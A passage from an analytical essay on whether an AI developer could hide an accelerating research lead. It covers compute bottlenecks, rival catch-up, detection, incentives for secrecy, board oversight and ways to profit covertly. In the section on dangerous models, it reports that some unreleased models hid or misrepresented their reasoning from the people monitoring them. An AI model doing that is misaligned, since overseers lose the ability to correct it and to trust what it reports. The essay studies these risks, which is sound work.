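Chan and colleagues used the same paper-count estimates and assumed that computing power and data posed no obstacle. They forecast that fully automating research would raise the pace of progress tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The paper carries weight because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Eth and Davidson are also authors, and the forecast relies on Ho and Whitfill's numbers, so it is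 not an independent measurement.

These estimates all concern full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI already speeds up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. They calculated that it would if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. That is below the threshold but rising, and the researchers call their calculation rough. Two of them, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a July note published by METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

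### Would a shortage of chips slow it down?

Ho and Whitfill's reduction to a third depends on how heavily progress relies on computing power as well as ideas, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If more careful thinking can replace some of the tests, a fixed supply of chips need not hold them up for long. Otherwise, a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

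The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, research labour can stand in for computing power, and if it is below 1, the scarcer of the two limits progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, based on how the companies' mix of chips and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. The estimate is 2.58, which would make a software-only intelligence explosion plausible. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate falls to about zero, meaning that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

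The answer depends on which assumption is right, and the data are too limited to settle it. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations. They had no direct figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

Eth and Davidson answer the chip objection by arguing that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. One day, a researcher might train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. Whitfill and Wu respond in the second version of their paper that the same efficiency gains let the company train bigger models, so the number of experiments it can run at the scale of its best model stays the same.

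Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to some extent, and might learn to do it better. But some of the most important ideas help much only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when trained with little. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the same problem and leaves the net effect open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of the feedback loop, does not include the computing power needed for experiments and training.

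Ho and Whitfill propose a useful experiment that would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much each group discovers. The companies with the most chips are best placed to run it, but they would have little reason to publish the result.

This dispute affects secrecy as well as speed, because a developer that needs more chips to keep accelerating has to buy them, and outsiders may notice. If it can keep accelerating without more chips, it could build a larger lead and hide it more easily.

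### How rivals catch up

A lead shrinks as rivals learn what the leader knows. Ideas spread through papers, conferences and conversation, and Ho and Whitfill note that OpenAI's own work often draws on academic research. A secretive developer can keep reading other people's papers without publishing its own, but it can't stop rivals from making the same discoveries. Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Automation weakens this channel, because AI systems doing research don't leave for a competitor.

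Rivals can also copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Because they must be able to query the model, they can distil the version on sale but not one the developer keeps in-house. Distillation therefore narrows the gap between public products but does not reduce the hidden part of a lead.

The most powerful check is that rivals automate too, which brings *n* closer to *m*, and they are already doing so. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically every part of the company, and Google uses it in almost all work that involves writing code. None of these reports measures research speed, but they make it hard to believe that only one company has automated.

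Public models also suggest that no company was far ahead of the field in spring 2026. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from that May that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by four months. If so, the leading company had at least one competitor no more than four months behind. The estimate covers only released models, however. If the leader also holds its models back for the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guessed, its best system is seven to thirteen months ahead of anything the public can download. Its lead over rivals could be smaller, since they hold models back too.

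Davidson and Houlden's model suggests that a four-month lead in automating AI research could grow to the equivalent of sixteen months of progress at the recent pace. Their median speed-up of 8 applies to software, which they take to account for half of AI progress, so with computing power fixed, overall progress would be four times as fast as it has been recently. Suppose a rival automates its research four months after the leader and speeds up just as much. It is never more than four months behind on the calendar, but once both have automated, each of those months represents four months of progress at the recent pace. Neither company has to do anything unusual for this to happen, and the leader need not keep its secret for long.

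### What outsiders could notice

Companies would build most of the data centres needed for a secret intelligence explosion beforehand, for ordinary commercial reasons. Sceptics in online debates often first point out that satellites can photograph data centres and that their power demand is hard to hide. But a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are serving customers or running AI researchers.

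The research might not need many of the chips either. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models produce) a day. AI agents doing research tasks of up to eight hours used about half a million tokens each. If an expert-level AI needed as much computing power as today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. One per cent of that capacity would equal 200,000 researchers, and customers would hardly notice the loss. Experiments would also need chips, and if a shortage of chips for experiments limited the research, the company might have to ration its customers' use or raise prices.

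Someone could try to add up a company's chips, subtract what its customers use and look for an unexplained remainder, but companies rarely disclose how much computing power each public model uses. A developer could also throw off this estimate by selling a small, cheap model that performs well enough to compete.

Outsiders can learn of a developer's lead from a withheld product only if they know the product exists. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after describing a stronger model, Mythos Preview. On the company's own index, Opus 4.7 fell on the old trend line, so anyone following only the models on sale would have seen no acceleration. Anthropic had announced the stronger model, but it could have kept that model secret.

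Progress can be smooth inside a company and look sudden outside it, so a secret explosion does not require a sudden leap, which technology rarely makes. If a developer works at five times the ordinary pace and still releases a model every four months, each release contains twenty months of ordinary progress. The jumps would be striking, but outsiders would see them only after the progress had happened, and a company that wanted to avoid attention could release weaker versions.

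Hiring and publishing give weaker clues. A company that had automated its research might stop recruiting junior engineers, but companies freeze hiring for many reasons. A run of remarkable scientific results would show that the company had something new, but it could delay publishing them. A lack of publications would be just as hard to interpret, since developers already keep much of their research private.

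Another objection is that a company may need customers' conversations as training data, which would force it to keep its best model on sale. Chan and colleagues' account of recent training methods suggests that this is true in some fields but not others. In mathematics and coding, models learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Much AI research works the same way, with agents testing a change and seeing whether it helps. Biology depends more on slow laboratory results.

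The best objection to the idea that a developer could build a large lead unnoticed may be that it needs money, and investors want to see products and growth. Anthropic disclosed in November, in a filing to go public, that its research had sped up enough to meet its own threshold. Still, a developer could fund itself for some time with income from weaker models, and a private company tells its investors less than a listed one tells the market.

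A slightly better model also helps to build the next one, so a hidden lead in AI research could matter even though cheap models already do much of what expensive ones do. Some sceptics expect competition from cheap models to make such a lead pointless. Their argument is stronger for everyday office work, where it gives good reason to doubt that the best model will earn its owner a fortune. They also argue that if only one or two companies could attempt to build a hidden lead, governments would know whom to watch. Governments would still need to see how a company divides its chips between customers, experiments and AI researchers, and only the company has those figures.

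## Why would a developer hide its speed-up, and who inside would know?

Outsiders cannot work out a developer's pace of research without figures that only the company holds, so what they learn depends largely on whether its leaders want to share those figures. Leaders now have strong reasons both to share them and to keep them secret, and faster research would mostly strengthen the reasons for secrecy.

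### Reasons to keep quiet

The most ordinary reason is competition. A method that doubles the pace of research is worth more while rivals lack it, and Anthropic gave this reason for cutting most of the evidence from METR's assessment. The company also restricts what outsiders can do with its models. In the document released with its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it announced new measures because recent models could speed up their own development. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) discussed these measures under the heading "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". He also quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who complained that Anthropic let itself use its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried. Howard, who did not want a slowdown himself, argued that a company that does want one and has the best model should stop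 its own staff from using it for frontier research.

Leaders may also fear that someone will stop them. In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo expects them to worry about a public backlash and, more privately, about a government shutting them down. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. Patel adds that they may fear angry workers. He thinks AI is a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. After that, each new release would visibly threaten another group of employees, while secret research would not provoke the same reaction.

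Politics may already be slowing releases. In August 2026 Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had fitted their models with overly aggressive filters to reassure regulators, and that the gap between their public and in-house models was widening. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported his remarks in *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, a title meaning roughly that the stronger the models get, the less the companies dare release them.

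Some models may be too dangerous to sell. On 24 November 2026 Axios published a story by Mills that drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Internal tests had shown that the models were very hard to contain. Some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresented it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house and whether to train new ones at all, though some thought the problems could be fixed.

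OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even when this hurt the company. Mills's sources are anonymous, and she doesn't say how many employees share the view. But neither company disputed in its reply that such models exist or that staff are worried about them.

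Patel takes the point in Anthropic's reply further. If a developer's monitoring cannot catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he argues, it cannot catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data either. He calls the problems of safe release a subset of the problems of safe self-improvement. That is not quite right, because a public model faces millions of strangers, some of whom will keep trying to trick it, while a company can choose and watch its own staff. A developer could reasonably trust a model with its staff but not with the public. But this difference matters only for misuse by people. If the model itself is deceptive, keeping it in-house to build its successor may be the most dangerous way to use it.

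### Why the gap could widen by default

Patel's main argument, published on 2 December 2026, is that the gap between what a developer has internally and what it has released will grow even if nobody sets out to deceive anyone. When progress is faster, the same release delay produces a larger gap. He expects the delay to lengthen too, because a release costs more and earns less as research speeds up.

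Releasing a model takes time away from research. The company has to build filters against misuse, design the product, agree on security with its cloud partners, and involve lawyers and press officers. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but AI research hardly needs, such as designing slides. If all this sets research back by two weeks, a company working at the ordinary pace loses two weeks of progress, while one working five times as fast loses ten weeks' worth of ordinary progress.

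Meanwhile, customers matter less to the developer. Patel expects a company to earn far more in the long run by being first to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) than by selling a little more of what it has now. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he cites a leaked letter to investors from the fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimated that Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of the company's computing power went to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. If a given amount of use takes the same computing power inside and outside the company, customers get less than 30% of the total, Anthropic's own use takes less than 15%, and training and experiments take more than 55%. If the fund's estimates are roughly right,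 Anthropic would free up less than a third of its chips by no longer serving customers.

The company would also lose the income that pays for the other two-thirds. Patel has to assume that it can do without much of this income or earn it with older models, which is the main weakness in his argument. AI could also do much of the release work, which would lower its cost. If a rival has a similar model, a company that delays its release loses customers to that rival.

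The few recorded release delays do not yet show a trend. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its main training run. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that his company had held back Mythos for four months. That delay was shorter, but the comparison covers only two models from two companies. Patel is forecasting what companies will do if they follow their incentives, so he wants a rule against building on a model that the public cannot use.

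### Withholding, hiding, and publishing without evidence

Mythos shows the difference between hiding a model and withholding it. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, 2026) reports that, by Amodei's account, Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February 2026, gave a small group of partners access so that they could strengthen their cyber defences, and opened it to the public in June. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. So the company had it for about two months before announcing it, and for about another two the public knew about it but could not use it.

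People outside could respond only in the second period, when companies could prepare for attacks, politicians could ask questions and rivals could estimate how far behind they were. Every safety reason in Mills's story supports withholding a model, but hardly any supports keeping its existence secret. Security is a partial exception, because thieves and foreign spies have more reason to look for a model they have heard of.

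Companies also sometimes disclose only part of what they have. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the public knows that the model exists but not how good it is at AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes notes on unreleased models and refers to one system only as "Model 2".

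A company could announce every model on the day it finished training and still hide a speed-up by not saying how much AI had helped to build the model or how soon the next would follow. It could also let an estimate of its speed be published without most of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's estimate. Amodei acknowledged the general problem in September, writing that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

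If the assessor may disclose the cuts, as METR could in November, outsiders can at least see that something is missing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that an earlier contract gave Anthropic more control, including the power to veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. If Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have learned that there was a review.

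### Reasons to speak up

However, companies also gain a lot from looking fast, because investors pay for growth. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must also warn investors about serious risks. Anthropic had a legal reason to warn investors that it was close to its own acceleration threshold, since American law makes a company liable for leaving important facts out of a stock market filing.

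Openness may also help with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to name the practice to the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. He was describing safety practices, but publishing how fast research is moving could attract the same people.

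Limiting access to a model can help market it. After Anthropic limited Mythos to a chosen group, the board of an Asian bank called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access too, according to *Release tension* (2026), a magazine article that described exclusivity as a powerful marketing tool. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus complains that Anthropic called its model dangerous, added some guardrails and then sold it to anyone who could pay. He compares this to 2019, when OpenAI said that its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release in full. Several of the people behind that announcement, including Amodei, later founded Anthropic. But the precedent doesn't show that the later warning was false. Mythos could be both dangerous and well marketed, and losing four months of sales is an expensive way to advertise a model.

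A company may also want regulators to slow its rivals, and warning about its own speed puts it in a better position to help write the rules. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Scientific American noted that it looks awkward for a front-runner to call for a slowdown. Suspicion grew in October, when a draft federal law written by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger than an existing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

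OpenAI gives a more public-spirited reason for disclosure. In its September report on research acceleration, the company said that people cannot have a meaningful voice in how AI develops unless they understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside the labs. It published a second report in November, with its own version of the capability index. The stated reason may well be sincere, and it is also useful to a company that wants the public to trust it.

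Most of these motives give a company reason to announce that it is fast, but few give it reason to let others check. Fear of helping rivals discourages it from publishing the evidence behind a headline figure much more than the figure itself. A company under all these pressures would publish the figure and keep the evidence, which is largely what Anthropic has done.

### Does this openness answer the worry?

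Public statements by Anthropic's leaders contradict the simplest version, in which a developer starts to automate its research and tells nobody. In May 2026 co-founder Jack Clark told Axios that by the end of 2028 an AI system would more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself when asked. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the prediction together with a company paper that warned of an intelligence explosion. In September chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

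But they wrote it when research was moving perhaps twice as fast as before, and when both companies needed staff, customers and investors. Automation weakens each of those needs. A company whose researchers are mostly AI has fewer people to recruit and, if Patel is right, cares less about customers. But its fear of being shut down grows with the power of what it has built. The law on stock market filings would still apply to a listed company, but the company might satisfy it by saying "significantly faster" whether research was moving at three times the old pace or ten.

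Today's openness is good evidence about how companies behave when their research speeds up about twofold, but weak evidence about how they would behave at tenfold. The worry that they would hide a larger speed-up should shrink if Anthropic and OpenAI publish more of their measurements at three times the old pace than they do now, and grow if they publish vaguer figures or let assessors disclose less.

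An employee who told a journalist that AI was greatly speeding up research would add little to what the companies already say publicly. To raise an alarm, the employee would have to show how large the speed-up was, probably with test scores or internal documents. Copying those is far riskier than talking, and whistleblower law protects only some disclosures.

### How many people would know

Kokotajlo expects developers to split their staff into closed groups, so that only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the newest systems can do. He thinks AI could do so much of the work that a secret project would need fewer people than Google's Project Maven or Dragonfly. Maven analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Dragonfly was a planned censored search engine for China. Google gave up both after employees protested in 2018. The news site The Intercept,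 which exposed Dragonfly, reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff had known about it.

A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a chance *p* of revealing it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that *N* people keep it for *T* months is

(1 − *p*)^(*N* × *T*)

If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking each month, 300 people keep a secret for six months about 17% of the time, and 30 people about 84% of the time. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and people do not decide independently, since one resignation can encourage others. But a company would probably choose the 30 for their loyalty and watch them more closely, making a leak from the small group even less likely. Kokotajlo expects leaders to have to decide whether to let their security team use AI to identify employees who might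 be leaking.

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought argue that anyone who wants to misuse an organisation normally needs many people to go along, and any of them can refuse, resign or tell someone. AI workers remove that check if they obey. They cannot resign or confide in a friend outside work, and their owner can read everything they write and delete what they remember.

A developer could, however, train its models to refuse illegitimate orders, or even to report them, and an AI that refused would be harder to intimidate than an employee who needs the salary. In Anthropic's August risk report, Claude reviews the company's own case on misalignment. But the people whose orders an AI might refuse also decide how to train it. Kokotajlo says a small group would make such choices in private, including whether an AI should defy its instructions and go to the public if it sees that the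 people in charge have become corrupt.

No such closed group is visible at Anthropic or OpenAI today. Anthropic's staff voted by emoji on how much its best in-house model sped them up, which suggests that many of them had used it. Mills found more than two dozen people willing to discuss unreleased models, several of whom thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Kokotajlo expects such a group when AI can do most of the research. An early sign would be a company no longer giving most of its researchers its best model.

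### What a board can see

A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, so in principle it could stop one who misused a secret lead. But directors usually meet only a few times a year, and they depend on papers that executives prepare.

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said in a podcast interview the following May that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, answered that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The two sides still disagree about Altman's conduct. The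 directors were bound to hear of ChatGPT eventually because it was a public product, but no public release would alert them to a model used only inside the company.

OpenAI's board reinstated its chief executive five days after dismissing him, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Staff might also use this power to remove a chief executive. They had it because the company could not run without them, but a developer that had automated its research would no longer depend on its staff in this way.

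Employees can also report to directors directly, but they may be punished for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, says that the company reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about weak security, and that managers cited the memo when they dismissed him in 2024. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to the dismissal. Even if OpenAI is right, a colleague who heard his account would hesitate to write to the board.

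Suspicious directors could ask the chief executive how fast research is going, but they could not work out the figure from a slide and an hour's discussion. METR spent eleven weeks on that question with access to Anthropic's internal data and still could not pin the figure down. The executive could also mislead the board without lying. Anthropic's public statement in August that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2 was true, but a board that heard only that would have come away with the wrong idea.

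The executives may also be mistaken. Kokotajlo thinks the people in charge of such a project will want to believe they have not been taking huge risks, and will judge the evidence accordingly. Directors who questioned them closely would then get answers that were honest and confident but wrong. The directors could find the mistake only by seeing the test scores for unreleased models themselves, with help from someone whose job does not depend on the chief executive.

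## How could an unreleased lead become economic power?

A chief executive who kept a lead from the board would still need a way to make money from it. Selling access to the model would show customers what it can do and let rivals distil it. Even an announcement can help imitators. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with the computing power it used to answer. A developer that wants to keep its lead hidden therefore has to sell something other than the model.

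### Trading on financial markets

A developer could profit from an unreleased model by trading, since traders do not have to explain why they buy. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted by the news site gentic.news, argues that markets would be the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI. He thinks the first company to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". A good forecast is also worth more to one trader than to many, because each person who acts on it moves the price closer to the forecast price.

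The developer would use capital, market data and computing power to make money by trading. Market depth, meaning how much someone can trade before moving the price, limits the profit. A large buyer pushes the price up and pays more for each further share. Traders commonly estimate that this extra cost per share grows with the square root of the buyer's fraction of the day's trading.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that shares worth $500 billion change hands each day and that a typical share price moves 2% a day. A hidden model picks trades that gain *e* on average within a day, before costs, and the developer accounts for a fraction *f* of all trading. Its daily profit is

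$500 billion × *f* × (*e* − 2% × √*f*)

Profit is highest when the cost of moving prices eats up two-thirds of the gain. Over 250 trading days, that produces these results:

| Average gain before costs (*e*) | Most profitable share of the market (*f*) | Traded per day | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1% | $5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 0.6% | 4% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.9% | 9% | $45 billion | $34 billion |

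Doubling a trading model's edge multiplies profit by eight, because the developer can profitably trade four times the volume and make twice as much on each dollar traded.

The firms on the other side of these trades would notice first, because they would keep losing money to the same client, and they would offer it worse prices. Regulators would know the trader's name, since American rules require anyone who trades $20 million of listed shares in a day to register as a large trader. The public would see less. Managers of more than $100 million in listed shares must publish their holdings every quarter, but a firm that closed its positions each evening would have little to report.

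None of these people would learn how the trader chose its trades. A profit of $10 billion would not reveal the trader's method either, since the trading firm Jane Street made more than $20 billion from trading in 2024. A newcomer that accounted for 9% of all share trading would attract much more attention.

Even the largest profit in the table would not cover a frontier developer's spending. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that OpenAI was on track to spend $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years, or $140 billion to $175 billion a year. The example leaves out bonds, currencies and commodities, which would raise the profit. But a trading edge may be hard to get. According to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*, trading firms build their own models because those from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Mythos, are not good enough at predicting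 prices two minutes ahead. A hidden general model might have to design a specialised one before it could make money from trading.

A developer could also trade on advance knowledge of its own releases. When Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work in February 2026, shares in the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell sharply. Anyone who knew the release date in advance could have bet against those shares without a superhuman forecast. But regulators look for trades placed just before a large price move, so these trades would be easier to catch than small daily ones.

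### Inventions and other industries

A developer could use its model to invent drugs, materials or chip designs and sell or license them. It would need laboratories to test the ideas, as well as computing power. Buyers would see the product but could not query the model behind it. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, but an applicant has to explain only how the invention works, not how anyone thought of it. American courts accept only humans as inventors, which gives a company a reason to play down the AI's role.

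Outsiders might become suspicious if one AI company filed patents in a dozen unrelated fields, though the company could spread them over several subsidiaries or keep some inventions as trade secrets. The bigger drawback is time, since a new drug, for example, needs years of clinical trials before it earns anything, and by then rivals may have caught up.

Entering other industries would bring in money sooner. The developer would supply copies of its model, some human staff and any licences the work requires, and sell finished work such as software, company accounts or legal contracts. Clients would not have to know who or what did the work. Competitors would notice within months that a firm with few employees was undercutting them, and might at first attribute its low prices to cheap labour abroad or subsidies from investors.

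Developers are already entering their customers' industries, though openly. Brookings describes how Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code came to compete with Cursor, a coding app whose maker was one of Anthropic's best customers. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product, and it has cut companies off, including Windsurf, a coding-app start-up that OpenAI was about to buy in April 2025.

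Brookings doubts that such cut-offs can destroy a rival while Google and OpenAI offer equally good models, and cheap open models from China are another alternative. A hidden lead would weaken this protection because, although Cursor could still switch suppliers, every model on sale would be weaker than the one its competitor was using in-house.

### Chips, energy and factories

Buying chips and energy makes a lead last longer because the developer can run more AI workers and its rivals fewer. Forethought describes how a company that automated its research first might buy up most of the world's AI computing power, either because it could use each chip better and so pay more for it, or because its demonstrations attracted more investment.

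A secretive company would have to show those demonstrations to a few investors in confidence or find the money elsewhere, and it would need a lot. Brookings cites an estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon alone will spend $610 billion on capital projects in 2026. Chip makers and power companies would notice a huge order immediately, but both the order and the data centres would look like ordinary expansion.

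Forethought also considers whether such a company could outgrow the rest of the world's economy. It would need more factories, machines and robots than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But the essay estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI arrives. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. A later note raises the odds, because an intelligence explosion in software might come first and produce better robots. It still calls the outcome plausible but unlikely, partly because the government would have strong security reasons to step in.

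### Who got into Claude Mythos

A developer can also give a few chosen partners early access, which can earn it fees and goodwill and let it influence which companies get ahead. Anthropic did this openly in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Google makes rival models, so Anthropic cannot have been trying to keep Mythos from every competitor.

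Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also promised up to $100 million in free use, so many partners probably paid little at first. Customers had to be on an approved list to use the model through Amazon's cloud, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software got priority.

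According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements.

In April, large American banks had Anthropic's Mythos model and European banks did not, and the banks left out complained. Reuters described a scramble among the world's banks to test it (*Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, 2026). Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). Eight days later, Michael Theurer, the central bank's chief supervisor, said that European banks needed Mythos to protect themselves from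 attacks by this kind of AI (Reuters, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026).

Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by 12 May the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times and still had no access to the model. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission its own cyber model. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, said that by choosing who got such models Anthropic had created "a bottleneck for access to this power". British banks were still waiting for access in July. In *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, Seers quotes a government adviser who said that the few banks in Britain with access were mainly local branches of American lenders.

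The American government also influenced these choices. The White House opposed wider access on security grounds. After Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, the government ordered it to suspend all access, then at the end of the month allowed it to supply trusted American organisations again. A developer that uses its lead openly may therefore lose control over who benefits, which gives it another reason to keep the lead secret.

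Any edge the first partners had was probably short-lived. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now lists a price of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. The public can buy the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with safeguards that limit it in risky areas.

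### How much could a developer earn without revealing why?

The simplest way to disguise income from the hidden model may be to use it to improve products already on sale. The model could write better software, make older models cheaper to run and handle customers' problems faster. Sales would rise, and outsiders would credit good management. Financial trading hides the model just as well, but the profits are limited. Giving partners access hardly hides it at all, unless there are very few partners and none of them talks about it.

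The online essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* suggests tracking how fast companies' annual recurring revenue grows, to see whether one is pulling away from its competitors. Revenue growth is a useful warning of growing economic power, but a poor test of whether a company has a secret lead, because AI companies' sales also grow quickly for ordinary reasons. A publicly traded company would have to report a large trading business separately, while a private one could hide it.

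A developer could plausibly earn tens of billions of dollars a year from a hidden model without outsiders being sure of it, but it could not earn trillions that way. Forethought's paper on coups predicts that advanced AI will be able to earn trillions. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company today earns even 1% of world output (a little over $1 trillion). A developer that passed that mark would attract widespread attention, whatever it said about the source of the money.

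### Why technical leads usually fade

Economists have good reasons to doubt that such a lead would last. Imitators can copy what the leader had to discover, which is one reason Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States while they were catching up. New technology also brings gains slowly. Nagel (2026), in *Already here, not yet everywhere*, notes that electricity brought limited gains at first because firms bought electric motors without reorganising production, though he thinks AI could spread considerably faster.

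AI also needs factories, materials and people to act on its ideas, and these are spread around the world. Forethought imagines superintelligent American systems telling workers in German factories how to build robots. The factory owners could keep most of the profit if several AI companies compete to give the instructions, but if only one company can give them, that company could take most of it.

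People who expect a lasting lead argue that earlier leaders depended on workers. Someone with a better steam engine still had to hire people, who expected a share of the profits. An AI developer could instead spend its profits on chips to run AI workers, without having to give them a share. Forethought estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one project could afford to run one to ten billion copies, each working about five times a person's hours. On this view, a developer with a lead in AI would also lead in supplying labour, which every other industry needs.

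*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines when a lead fades or grows. Its model has two economies, a leader and a follower. Better AI leads to wider use, the leader learns from that use how to improve its AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The follower can reduce the lead by copying and investing. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, varying the strength of each effect.

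When the leader had a six-month head start, the gap closed in only 20% to 22% of runs. In 45% to 53% of runs, the leader's income per head reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Varying the head start from three months to two years hardly changed how often the gap closed, which depended on the strength of the feedback. A longer head start mostly made extreme gaps more common.

These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma treated every value in his ranges as equally likely and had no evidence for the ranges of some of the most important effects. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, although he finds that relaxing this assumption does not always rescue the follower. A company is also more vulnerable than a country, because the government can tax it, regulate it or break it up.

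Unlike a country, a company has a single leadership that decides what to sell, and Forethought thinks this makes it easier to stop technology from spreading. But a developer that sold less to protect its lead would have less money to buy chips, which would weaken the feedback between income and hardware in the RAND model. How far a lead could grow in secret therefore depends on how much the company can earn from trading and from goods that do not reveal the model.

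### What competition law can reach
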